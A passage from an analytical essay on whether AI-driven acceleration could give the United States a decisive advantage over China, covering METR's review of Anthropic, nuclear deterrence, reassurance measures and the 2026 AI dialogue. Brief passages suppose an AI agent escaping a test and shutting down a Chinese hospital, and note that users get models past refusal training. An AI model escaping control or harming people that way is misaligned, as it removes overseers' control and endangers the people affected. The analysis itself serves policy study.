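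The acceleration METR found is probably real, but its size and causes are much less certain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and Salvaggio points out that the company commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had an obvious interest in appearing close to a major breakthrough. But METR had the right to disclose whether its conclusions depended heavily on redacted evidence, and some of those conclusions were awkward for the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July.

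#### When the loop feeds itself

Doubling the pace of AI progress would not by itself be an intelligence explosion. Technologies have long helped to improve themselves (engineers use computers to design computers) without causing runaway progress, because further improvements also become harder to find. AI would cause an intelligence explosion only if each advance made the next one easier by more than enough to offset this growing difficulty.

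Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition that researchers could in principle measure. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress speeds up without any further growth in staff or computing power if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

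Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The return to research is roughly 1, since research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both been tripling every year. Capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient is estimated to add about 0.065 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if that gain raises research effort by at least 1 per cent, or about 15 per cent for each full point.

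When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that it made them four times as fast. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain over that range would be only about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the gain was that large and conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, though the effect per point seems to be growing.

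METR's figures are newer. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would exceed the 15 per cent mark if the newer model scored fewer than about five points higher. But the answers came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them. If staff were twelve times as productive and only their work limited progress, one would expect Anthropic to have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Part of the gap may be due to delay, since the newest models finished training only in September and October. The rest suggests that staff overestimate the gain or that something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress.

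METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck to AI self-improvement, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. Cunningham and colleagues say progress could be limited by the computing power needed to test ideas, a shortage of high-quality data, or a lack of further easy improvements. Huxiu adds the cost of checking, which in one study made up 75 to 94 per cent of the cost of self-improvement. It concludes that parts of the self-improvement loop work, but nobody has made the whole loop work.

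The order in which AI gains abilities also matters a great deal for military power. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to accelerate first in work that a computer can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly in messier fields. An AI that can rewrite its own code overnight may still need years of sea trials to learn to find a submarine. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce superhuman programmers and hackers well before it produces superintelligence.

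It may also be hard to recognise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI research can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence about whether AI research has become self-amplifying.

#### The forecasts

Published forecasts run from 2027 to the late 2040s, partly because they cover different milestones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report, suggests from a simple extrapolation that fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away. OpenAI's own target is to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could build its own successor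 without help. None of these is a forecast of superintelligence, let alone military dominance.

In a METR study of August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave 8 per cent. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as well as more hardware. The 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is a different measure, but it makes those forecasts look rather low.

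The longest forecast comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues describe. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Doing so would be far harder than automating AI research, and the survey is old by the field's standards. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

People may also choose to slow AI development. Dario Amodei called for this in September 2026, and The Indian Express reports that three rival laboratories supported him while President Trump and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed the idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least twenty American data centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Any such delay would give Chinese laboratories time to catch up unless they slowed down as well.

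### Would the lead last?

If Chinese laboratories follow the same path as American ones six months behind, the size of the technological gap depends on the speed of progress. At Anthropic's present pace, six months brings about as much progress as a year did at the old pace. Rendall and colleagues quote a prediction by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could deliver a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a six-month lag would amount to five years of progress. This is still well short of the twenty or thirty years' lead that Aschenbrenner attributes to the coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991, so a short lead would become decisive only if progress were faster still or if the lead grew.

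Outsiders cannot easily tell how far ahead the Americans are. The models that sped up Anthropic's research were unreleased, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not accelerated. A Chinese model that matched the best released American model could still be several months behind what American researchers were using.

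China could close the gap without matching American research by copying published or leaked methods or by stealing the models themselves. IAPS argues that if China can keep stealing weights deep into an intelligence explosion, the United States may never have a large lead. Rendall and colleagues report that other analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Anthropic seems to take this danger seriously, since it redacted METR's report partly to avoid giving other developers what McCandlish called "a roadmap for others to go faster".

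China would have to keep stealing models, however. If AI were making ten years of progress in one year, a model stolen three months ago would be two and a half years of progress behind. Running the stolen models would also take computing power, and IAPS warns that China's shortage of it may prevent the country from competing even if it has the same models as the United States.

The size of this handicap depends on how far better models can make up for having less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues measure an AI workforce as the computing power available to run the models, multiplied by an adjustment for their quality. Existing estimates, which they consider out of date, imply that each extra point on the Epoch index is equivalent to having 16 to 35 per cent more workers. If, for illustration, China had a tenth of the computing power of the United States, its models would need to be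 8 to 15 points better for its AI workforce to be equally productive. Fifteen points is almost the whole gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if China stole the best American model, its AI workforce would be only a tenth the size of the American one.

Stolen algorithms may help even less, because there is evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. In the standard model, a country with the same algorithms and a tenth of the training compute gets a tenth of the effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outstrip the available compute, and the same country would get only a hundredth.

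If better algorithms need more hardware to be useful, Americans can worry less about theft, but runaway progress is also less likely, because American laboratories cannot go far without building more data centres and chip factories, which takes years. If better algorithms need little hardware, progress could be explosive, but a thief could use the same discoveries. An advantage that is both sudden and lasting requires either hardware needs between these extremes or very good security. For example, the United States might already have enough spare hardware for explosive progress when China does not.

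The lead also has to last until the United States has built whatever it needs to defeat China. James Fearon, whose theory of preventive war appeared earlier, discusses this problem in a chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. An AI might quickly design a highly effective drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, train the armed forces and make thousands of small decisions on which organisations disagree. Robots and AI managers could speed this up. Even so, a six-month lead in software would be worth little if the weapon took three years to build and China could see that it was being built.

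### Could AI defeat China's nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons have made it hard for any state to fully impose its political preferences on a rival that has them, as the security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. An American advantage would therefore hardly be decisive if China could still retaliate. To prevent retaliation, the United States would have to destroy China's nuclear weapons, stop China from giving the order to use them, intercept them in flight, or combine these methods.

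According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome deterrence, China has about 600 warheads, fewer than the United States or Russia, and its triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers may also be less developed. But even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective, the example given in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, would leave China with about 30 warheads. Those could still do vast damage to the United States, since a single warhead could destroy much of a city.

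Even a very high success rate against each target may not be enough to destroy them all. If an attacker has to destroy 100 launchers and each attack works 99 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 per cent, assuming the failures are independent. To be 95 per cent sure of getting them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent against each. In practice, one flawed satellite or piece of software could cause many attacks to fail together, which makes the result harder to predict and a total failure more likely.

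#### Finding and destroying the weapons

Unlike missile silos, submarines, mobile launchers and bombers move, so an attacker has to find them and track them until it strikes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* mentions satellites that detect submarine wakes, and vast numbers of autonomous sensors in the oceans and in space. AI would help most with sensor fusion, which means combining these faint and conflicting signals into one picture of where the weapons are.

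The attacker must then hit everything at nearly the same time, before Chinese commanders can respond. If it knows only roughly where a submarine is, it may have to use several nuclear warheads to cover a large area of ocean. China can make this harder by building decoys, which are much cheaper than real launchers. Fearon relays a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, China could keep missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, far from any American anti-submarine force. He also draws on Edward Geist, who argues that the sensor fusion problem may be impossible for any computer to solve because too much of the necessary information is missing.

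Fearon's strongest point is that nobody can rehearse a disarming attack on China, whereas an air traffic system can be improved by running it every day. The attack would depend on thousands of steps that had never been tried together, and an AI could estimate the chances of success only from simulations. Even if a superintelligent system could carry out the attack, an American president would have to trust its estimate without being able to verify it.

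#### Disabling the chain of command

The United States could instead try to stop China from ordering a launch. A superintelligent AI might hack into the command network, but China can disconnect its most important systems from outside networks, and probably has largely done so already. Some systems, especially those on submarines, must still receive radio signals. Fearon expects that strong encryption, together with printed code tables, could protect these links.

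A successful attack on the command system would have only a temporary effect. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that it might delay a Chinese decision by minutes or hours, giving the attacker more time to hunt the remaining weapons. This would help considerably, because the attacker would no longer have to hit everything at once. But a state that fears losing its leaders can arrange for retaliation without them, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system. IAPS also considers using tiny drones to jam missile launchers shut with small explosions, but expects that dozens of warheads would probably survive this too.

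#### Intercepting what is left

If an attack destroyed most of China's arsenal, missile defence would have to stop only the warheads that survived. Suppose 30 survive and the defence has a 90 per cent chance of intercepting each one. On average three would get through, and the chance of stopping all 30 would be about 4 per cent. Even with 99 per cent interception, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one reached its target.

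Existing systems fall far short of these rates against a large attack with decoys. A missile is easiest to hit just after launch, when it is slow and has not yet released its warheads, but the defender doesn't know where launches will come from and has to keep interceptors in orbit all over the world. By the essay's estimate, it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. The Trump administration estimated that its planned Golden Dome shield would take three years to build, which is generous according to the essay. China could use those years to build more missiles.

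China could also stop relying on missiles to deliver nuclear weapons. Fearon observes that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into the United States, and asks why a desperate government could not do the same with small nuclear weapons. An underwater drone could also carry a weapon close to a port. Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

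#### What superintelligence might change

The proponents of MAIM, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, take the prospect of a breakthrough more seriously. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of their position, accepts that a monopoly on power would probably require overcoming mutual assured destruction, which it calls "a high bar", but says a state with superintelligence might do this in several ways. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming attack practical. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, quotes a passage comparing a sole possessor of superintelligence to the conquistadors who met the Aztecs.

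These arguments rest on the idea that people cannot list everything a far greater intelligence might invent. The Aztecs could not have prepared for the weapons and diseases the Spanish brought, because they did not know such things existed. Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If one may assume any capability that physics allows, no policy makes sense except perhaps destroying all AI research at once.

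He is right that such an argument is useless for planning, but that doesn't make it false. His better reply is that some limits apply to any intelligence. No AI can know the result of a coin toss that a Chinese general has not yet made, so a navy that chooses its patrol routes at random denies even a superintelligence some of the information it needs. These limits make a perfectly reliable first strike very unlikely, but they don't rule out one with a good chance of success. How good that chance would have to be depends on the attacker.

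*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, in a reply to a reader, that a democratic government that cares about its citizens would want near certainty before attacking, but a government that cared less about them, or could use AI to rebuild its economy quickly after a nuclear war, might accept much worse odds. Even if runaway progress and a lasting lead were both certain, a 20 per cent chance of a usable first strike would make p only 0.2, which is below the more alarmed leaders' threshold.

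China's own AI industry also helps to protect its deterrent. The industry has to design decoys, find security holes and direct factories well enough to keep the outcome of an American attack uncertain, but it does not have to be the best in the world. For example, the essay predicts that superhuman persuasion would work well on unaided leaders but less well on leaders with trustworthy AI advisers. Its answer to whether the United States could undermine China's deterrent is "Probably not". Each year of uncertainty would give China another year to strengthen its forces. The argument is much weaker for countries that have nuclear weapons but no serious AI industry.

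The main danger is a rapid advance. New weapons in the Cold War arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt. The essay gives the hypothetical example of the United States acquiring modern intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could diversify its forces, and the Soviet Union would have been tempted to act first. Rodriguez, summarizing an interview with Winter-Levy and Lalwani, also acknowledges that a very fast takeoff could open dangerous windows of vulnerability. Fearon doubts that a small improvement in the odds would lead any government to plan a first strike in peacetime. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike first.

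### Could the United States outgrow China instead?

An American government with superintelligence could become rich enough to coerce China without ever attacking its nuclear forces. If AI raised American growth to 30 per cent a year while China's stayed at 5 per cent, the American economy would grow more than eightfold relative to China's in ten years. The United States could then outspend China on every kind of conventional weapon and offer other countries far more than China could for their loyalty.

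Fearon thinks being richer would matter less than it used to. Before nuclear weapons, a richer country could build a larger army and conquer a poorer one. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons have made it very hard to invade, and the United States hasn't been able to coerce it into giving them up. Fearon compares conventional conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear conflict to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. A poor country can outbid a rich one if it cares more about what is at stake. China would presumably care more about keeping its own government than the United States would about replacing it.

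On smaller matters, the United States may care as much as China does, or China may care too little to threaten nuclear war. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that nuclear deterrence "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion". *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a much richer United States could exploit this with a long series of limited demands. The United States might first gain overwhelming conventional superiority around Taiwan, then try to persuade the Chinese elite that a war there was hopeless, while using deniable attacks to slow China's industry and military research. The United States would risk misjudging how much China would tolerate. Leaders sometimes put up with a great deal and then react violently to something minor, and even a very capable AI might not predict when.

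The essay's historical example is the Soviet Union, which collapsed despite having thousands of nuclear weapons. The cost of competing with a richer rival contributed to the collapse, but so did many other factors, and North Korea has survived much greater poverty. China also has a large AI industry that could raise its growth. For the United States to outgrow China by this much, American AI would have to stay ahead for many years, and China would have to fail to copy whatever made the American economy grow.

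Economic dominance is therefore a slower and less complete route to the same position. China could probably still refuse demands that threatened the survival of its government, but it might have to give way on Taiwan's status, trade rules or access to technology. A Chinese leadership that regarded Taiwan as vital might see little difference between such concessions and outright defeat.

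## What the United States would do with it, and whether it could promise restraint

China would have reason to risk war over an American advantage only if it expected the United States to use that advantage against it. In the threshold calculation, h is the chance of this, and it was not given a value. Patell and Guest call the worst outcome "trampling", using an AI-enabled advantage to undermine another country's survival. An American government might instead use its advantage to get its way on Taiwan and trade, or mainly to make Americans richer.

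### Why Beijing might expect the worst

The United States has overthrown governments it disliked. It invaded Iraq in 2003 and removed Saddam Hussein, and in 2011 its air power helped Libyan rebels bring down Muammar Gaddafi, who had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003. It has never tried to overthrow a nuclear-armed government by force. A Chinese planner could conclude that nuclear weapons have protected the Communist Party better than American goodwill has, and a decisive strategic advantage would mean those weapons no longer protected it.

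American officials talk more about leadership than conquest, but their policy is plainly to keep China behind. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump as saying that the United States is "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". (His administration uses "superintelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general.) In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the same week that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. These statements and controls are consistent with ordinary rivalry, so they are weak evidence that the United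 States would dominate China if it could.

China's strongest reason for fear applies even to a well-meaning American government. An advantage is decisive only if it lasts, and to make it last the United States would have to stop China from ever building comparable AI. That would probably require some control over Chinese chip factories, data centres and research. If American leaders expected their lead to run out in three years, they would have to choose between using it before then and waiting for China to become their equal again, perhaps with a grudge. They would feel the same pressure towards preventive action that Chinese leaders would have felt before the United States gained the advantage.

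### Why the United States might hold back

Ruling a defeated country is much harder than defeating it. The American occupation of Iraq went badly, and Iraq had about 25 million people at the time, while China has 1.4 billion. AI might make surveillance and policing cheaper, but an American government could get most of what it wanted without them. Patell and Guest suggest that a country with powerful AI could outgrow and out-innovate its rivals, and that it would lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead.

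Trade is another reason for restraint. Bessent says that the United States wants to "de-risk" its economic ties with China, not cut them. China also has some leverage because it produces gallium, germanium and antimony, which American companies need for semiconductors and defence systems. It has suspended a ban on exporting them to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. However, a superintelligent AI might find substitutes for these minerals, and trade would then protect China less in the situation its leaders are worried about.

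Adding nuclear retaliation to this list would count it twice, because the probability p already includes the chance that the United States overcomes China's deterrent, and h is the chance of abuse once it has done so. The remaining restraints are the resources coercion would take, the gains from trade, and whatever moral and political limits American leaders still feel. The United States did not try to subjugate the Soviet Union during its four years of nuclear monopoly, which is some evidence of such limits, though it might not have succeeded. An outsider could reasonably put h well below a half. Chinese leaders may put it much higher, and their decision whether to attack would depend on their own estimate.

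### Why promises are hard to believe

On 1 December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China" or regime change. He also insisted on "a favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Patell and Guest describe private assurances of this kind as a classic case of cheap talk, and Colby's public one has much the same weakness, because a government that meant harm could easily say the same thing. They still see some value in diplomacy, because officials who stress the same aims for years give some evidence of what they want, and regular talks help the United States find out whether China believes it.

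Patell and Guest describe two deeper difficulties. The first, the power-shift problem, is that a promise has to hold after AI has freed the United States from most of the constraints it faces today. Its current behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do then, and penalties that look large now may not look large later. A forfeit of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of America's annual output today, but would be about 0.3 per cent if AI made the economy ten times as large.

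The other difficulty is that American intentions can change, which is the type-shift problem discussed earlier. At their meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump told Xi Jinping that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That assurance does not extend past the end of Trump's term in January 2029.

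Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could require the president to consult it before using force against a foreign state. Such a law could outlast a president, though Congress could also repeal it. Under current law, presidents have launched "limited" operations without Congress's prior approval, as in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018, and the Trump administration held that its 2025 strikes against Iran's nuclear programme did not need it either. The effect of a new law would depend heavily on its wording. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so it might not have applied to an automated first strike that was over in an hour.

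#### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an action that a restrained government would find worthwhile and a hostile one would not. Suppose that avoiding a Chinese attack is worth 40 to any American government, and that a hostile government expects to gain another 100 by dominating China later. A restrained government would spend up to 40 today to reassure China, but a hostile one would spend up to 140, so it could copy any gesture the restrained government was willing to make. Patell and Guest conclude that money spent in advance is a poor signal of restraint, as are regular payments that continue whatever the United States does.

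A penalty that applies only if the United States breaks its word works better. The restrained government never incurs it, and in this example a penalty greater than 100 deters the hostile one. The usual penalty is damage to a government's reputation. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which found that this can make assurances credible, but they doubt it would outweigh a gain as large as world dominance. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the United States benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States.

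Patell and Guest's most concrete alternative is an escrow, in which a third party holds something the United States values and returns it only if the United States keeps its promise. The United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked China, the host could seize or destroy them. To prevent that, the United States would have to overpower the host at the same time as China, which is harder than attacking China alone. Chips suit this arrangement because the United States could leave them in escrow indefinitely. If a deposit were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until it was returned and then attack. Patell and Guest also mention prized historical artefacts as a possible deposit, because AI could not make them more abundant.

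Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and the United States would give another country leverage over its most important technology. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

#### Giving up the ability

A foreclosure guarantee removes the option of trampling. Patell and Guest give the example of active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. An American drone swarm, for instance, might be unable to leave the airspace of the United States and its allies. The nearest precedent is the electronic lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without authorisation. But those locks restrain individual officers, and the government that installed them can open them.

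AI developers could also train their models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, and say so in the published documents that describe how the models should behave. This might have some value as a signal, but it is a weak guarantee, because users regularly get models to do things the developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training. Even a model that always refused might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

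China would also have to believe the guarantee. It would need to know that the American systems it could see were harmless and that there were no secret ones. Checking the visible systems might require access to details that American laboratories want to keep from Chinese competitors, and ruling out secret ones might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

Some measures could even backfire. Patell and Guest suggest tighter congressional oversight of secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, but warn that announcing the oversight might make rivals think such weapons were coming soon.

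### When partial reassurance is enough

These measures will probably fail, as Patell and Guest accept, if Chinese leaders are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it to dominate them. Leaders who are certain of American hostility will dismiss every friendly act as a trick, and the example of the two governments showed that a hostile government would have reason to fake such acts. Only a guarantee that China could verify for itself would help.

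Leaders who are less certain need much less reassurance. The more alarmed leaders in the threshold calculation put h at 0.9, and they prefer attacking to never attacking if p × h is above about 0.29. The table shows how far reassurance would have to lower h to change their minds, and the last column shows how strong the evidence would have to be. Evidence twice as likely to come from a restrained government as from a hostile one halves the odds of hostility, so odds of 9 to 1 become 4.5 to 1.

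| Chance of an American advantage (p) | These leaders hold back if h is below about | Evidence must be this many times likelier from a restrained government |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 22 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 3.5 |

At p = 0.4, two independent measures would be enough if a restrained government were twice as likely as a hostile one to adopt each of them. This is why Patell and Guest recommend layering several imperfect measures. But measures that a hostile government would adopt just as readily are no evidence of restraint, however many there are.

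The table also shows that reassurance can stop working. If diplomacy and new laws brought h down to 0.5, these leaders would hold back at p = 0.5 but prefer attacking at p = 0.7, even if their trust in the United States had not changed. American restraint would therefore have to become more convincing as American AI improved. This is easier if China expects to catch up eventually, because the restraint then has to last only until that happens.

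### Plans that need less trust

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate anyone. It would also watch Chinese AI closely, keep level with China or ahead of it, and make its own AI industry and society much harder to damage. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so resilience is the most important part of the plan.

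In the threshold calculation, resilience lowers r, the share of the danger that an attack would remove. If dispersing and protecting data centres cut r from 0.8 to 0.4, the p at which the more alarmed leaders should attack would rise from 0.32 to 0.64, even if they trusted the United States no more than before. But protection takes years to build, and China might be tempted to strike before it was finished. Protected data centres would also be useful to a government that did intend to dominate China, so building them would not in itself be reassuring.

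Mazarr is less worried about this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment would offer absolute dominance. Uneven progress is plausible for the reasons given in the previous section, but gradual progress is more doubtful after the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Mazarr himself says leaders' calculations could change if a single profound threshold appeared.

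He also wants to recreate what he thinks really kept the peace in the Cold War, the certainty that any attacker would suffer retaliation. This would reassure Beijing only if the United States accepted a Chinese deterrent it could not defeat. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes deliberately designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

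A second RAND proposal requires no promises from China. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States could start on this alone, which makes it more practical than an escrow. But it would do less to calm Chinese fears, unless China adopted a similar strategy and came to believe that it too could ride out an American lead.

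#### Limits that both sides can check

Negotiated limits would address the fear more directly, because they would lower p. If neither country could build AI capable of disarming the other, China would not have to guess what an American president would do with it. But each government would have to inspect the other's known AI systems and check for hidden ones. Special chips might one day enforce limits on how their owners use them. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop, which may be too long if the shorter forecasts are right.

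Neither government seems to want such limits anyway. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected new calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for more caution in developing AI. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. The two governments might be able to agree on such rules, but an AI under perfect American control could comply with all of them and still threaten China.

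### The talks that began in September 2026

The two governments have started talking about AI, mostly about accidents and misuse. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held a first dialogue in September as part of trade talks. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

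Such a channel could prevent a war that neither side wanted. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a Chinese hospital. China might mistake this for an attack unless the United States quickly explained what had happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. According to 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November meeting to discuss how to classify risks, how quickly to report them, and what should happen if a government failed to report them.

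On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

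Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but not specific limits on military systems. It also reports that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands. The new understanding might make an accidental war less likely, but it would not prevent a deliberate American attack, since a human president would be ordering it.

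The two governments set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue took place or produced anything. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

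## What Beijing believes and what it can observe

China's decision would depend on how likely its leaders think a decisive American advantage is, and they could be badly wrong. Suppose the more alarmed leaders in the threshold calculation believe the chance is 40 per cent when it is really 5. They would prefer attacking to never attacking, even though the danger almost certainly does not exist. If they believed the chance was 10 per cent when it was really 60, they would do nothing and might learn of their mistake too late. Patell and Guest point out that rivals who see American AI as a grave threat may take extreme action even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible.

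Chinese leaders would fear such an advantage only if they believed that AI far beyond today's is coming, that the first country to have it could dominate the rest, and that this country would be the United States. There is plenty of public evidence about what Chinese scientists and executives think of powerful AI, but much less about what the few people who would decide on war think, and hardly any of that concerns whether AI could let one country dominate the others.

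### What the leaders say

Xi Jinping's statements are the most important evidence of what Beijing believes, because he leads the Party and chairs the commission that commands the armed forces. In January 2026 he told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the industrial revolution, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity*. He also warned provincial governments against reckless spending, and he would probably worry less about idle data centres if he expected AI to settle the contest between the great powers within a few years.

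His tone became more urgent in the summer. On 8 July he told a gathering of scientists that the situation "urges people on, and also presses them", according to United Daily News. Nine days later he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and said AI should stay under human control. But his four recommendations covered economic development, security, cultural diversity and global governance, and none mentioned AGI or superintelligence. He also said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which could be a complaint about American dominance. In context, though, he was promoting a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai, and a speech to foreign guests is weak evidence of a leader's private fears.

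The Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials, holds study sessions at which experts brief it and Xi sets out his priorities. United Daily News reports that AI is the only frontier technology to have had two of these sessions. At the first, in 2018, Xi called AI an important means of winning the initiative in global technological competition. At the second, in April 2025, he stressed self-reliance, practical applications, and breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software. His language is competitive, but a country can win the initiative in technology, lose it and win it back, so he was not describing a contest that one country wins permanently.

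Later statements are similar. In October 2026 Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, spoke of the need to "develop, apply and govern" AI (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members*, 2026). When President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" and claimed that Xi seemed to like the term, Beijing neither confirmed nor denied the claim about Xi (The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*). A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of words and that the advancement of AI was an ongoing process (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). This reply was mostly politeness and is weak evidence of what Beijing believes about AI.

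#### Plans and targets

Chinese policy puts AI adoption first. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 also encourages Chinese researchers to explore paths to 通用人工智能, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or just "general-purpose AI". Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the phrase must now mean AGI, because the plan lists general-purpose large models separately.

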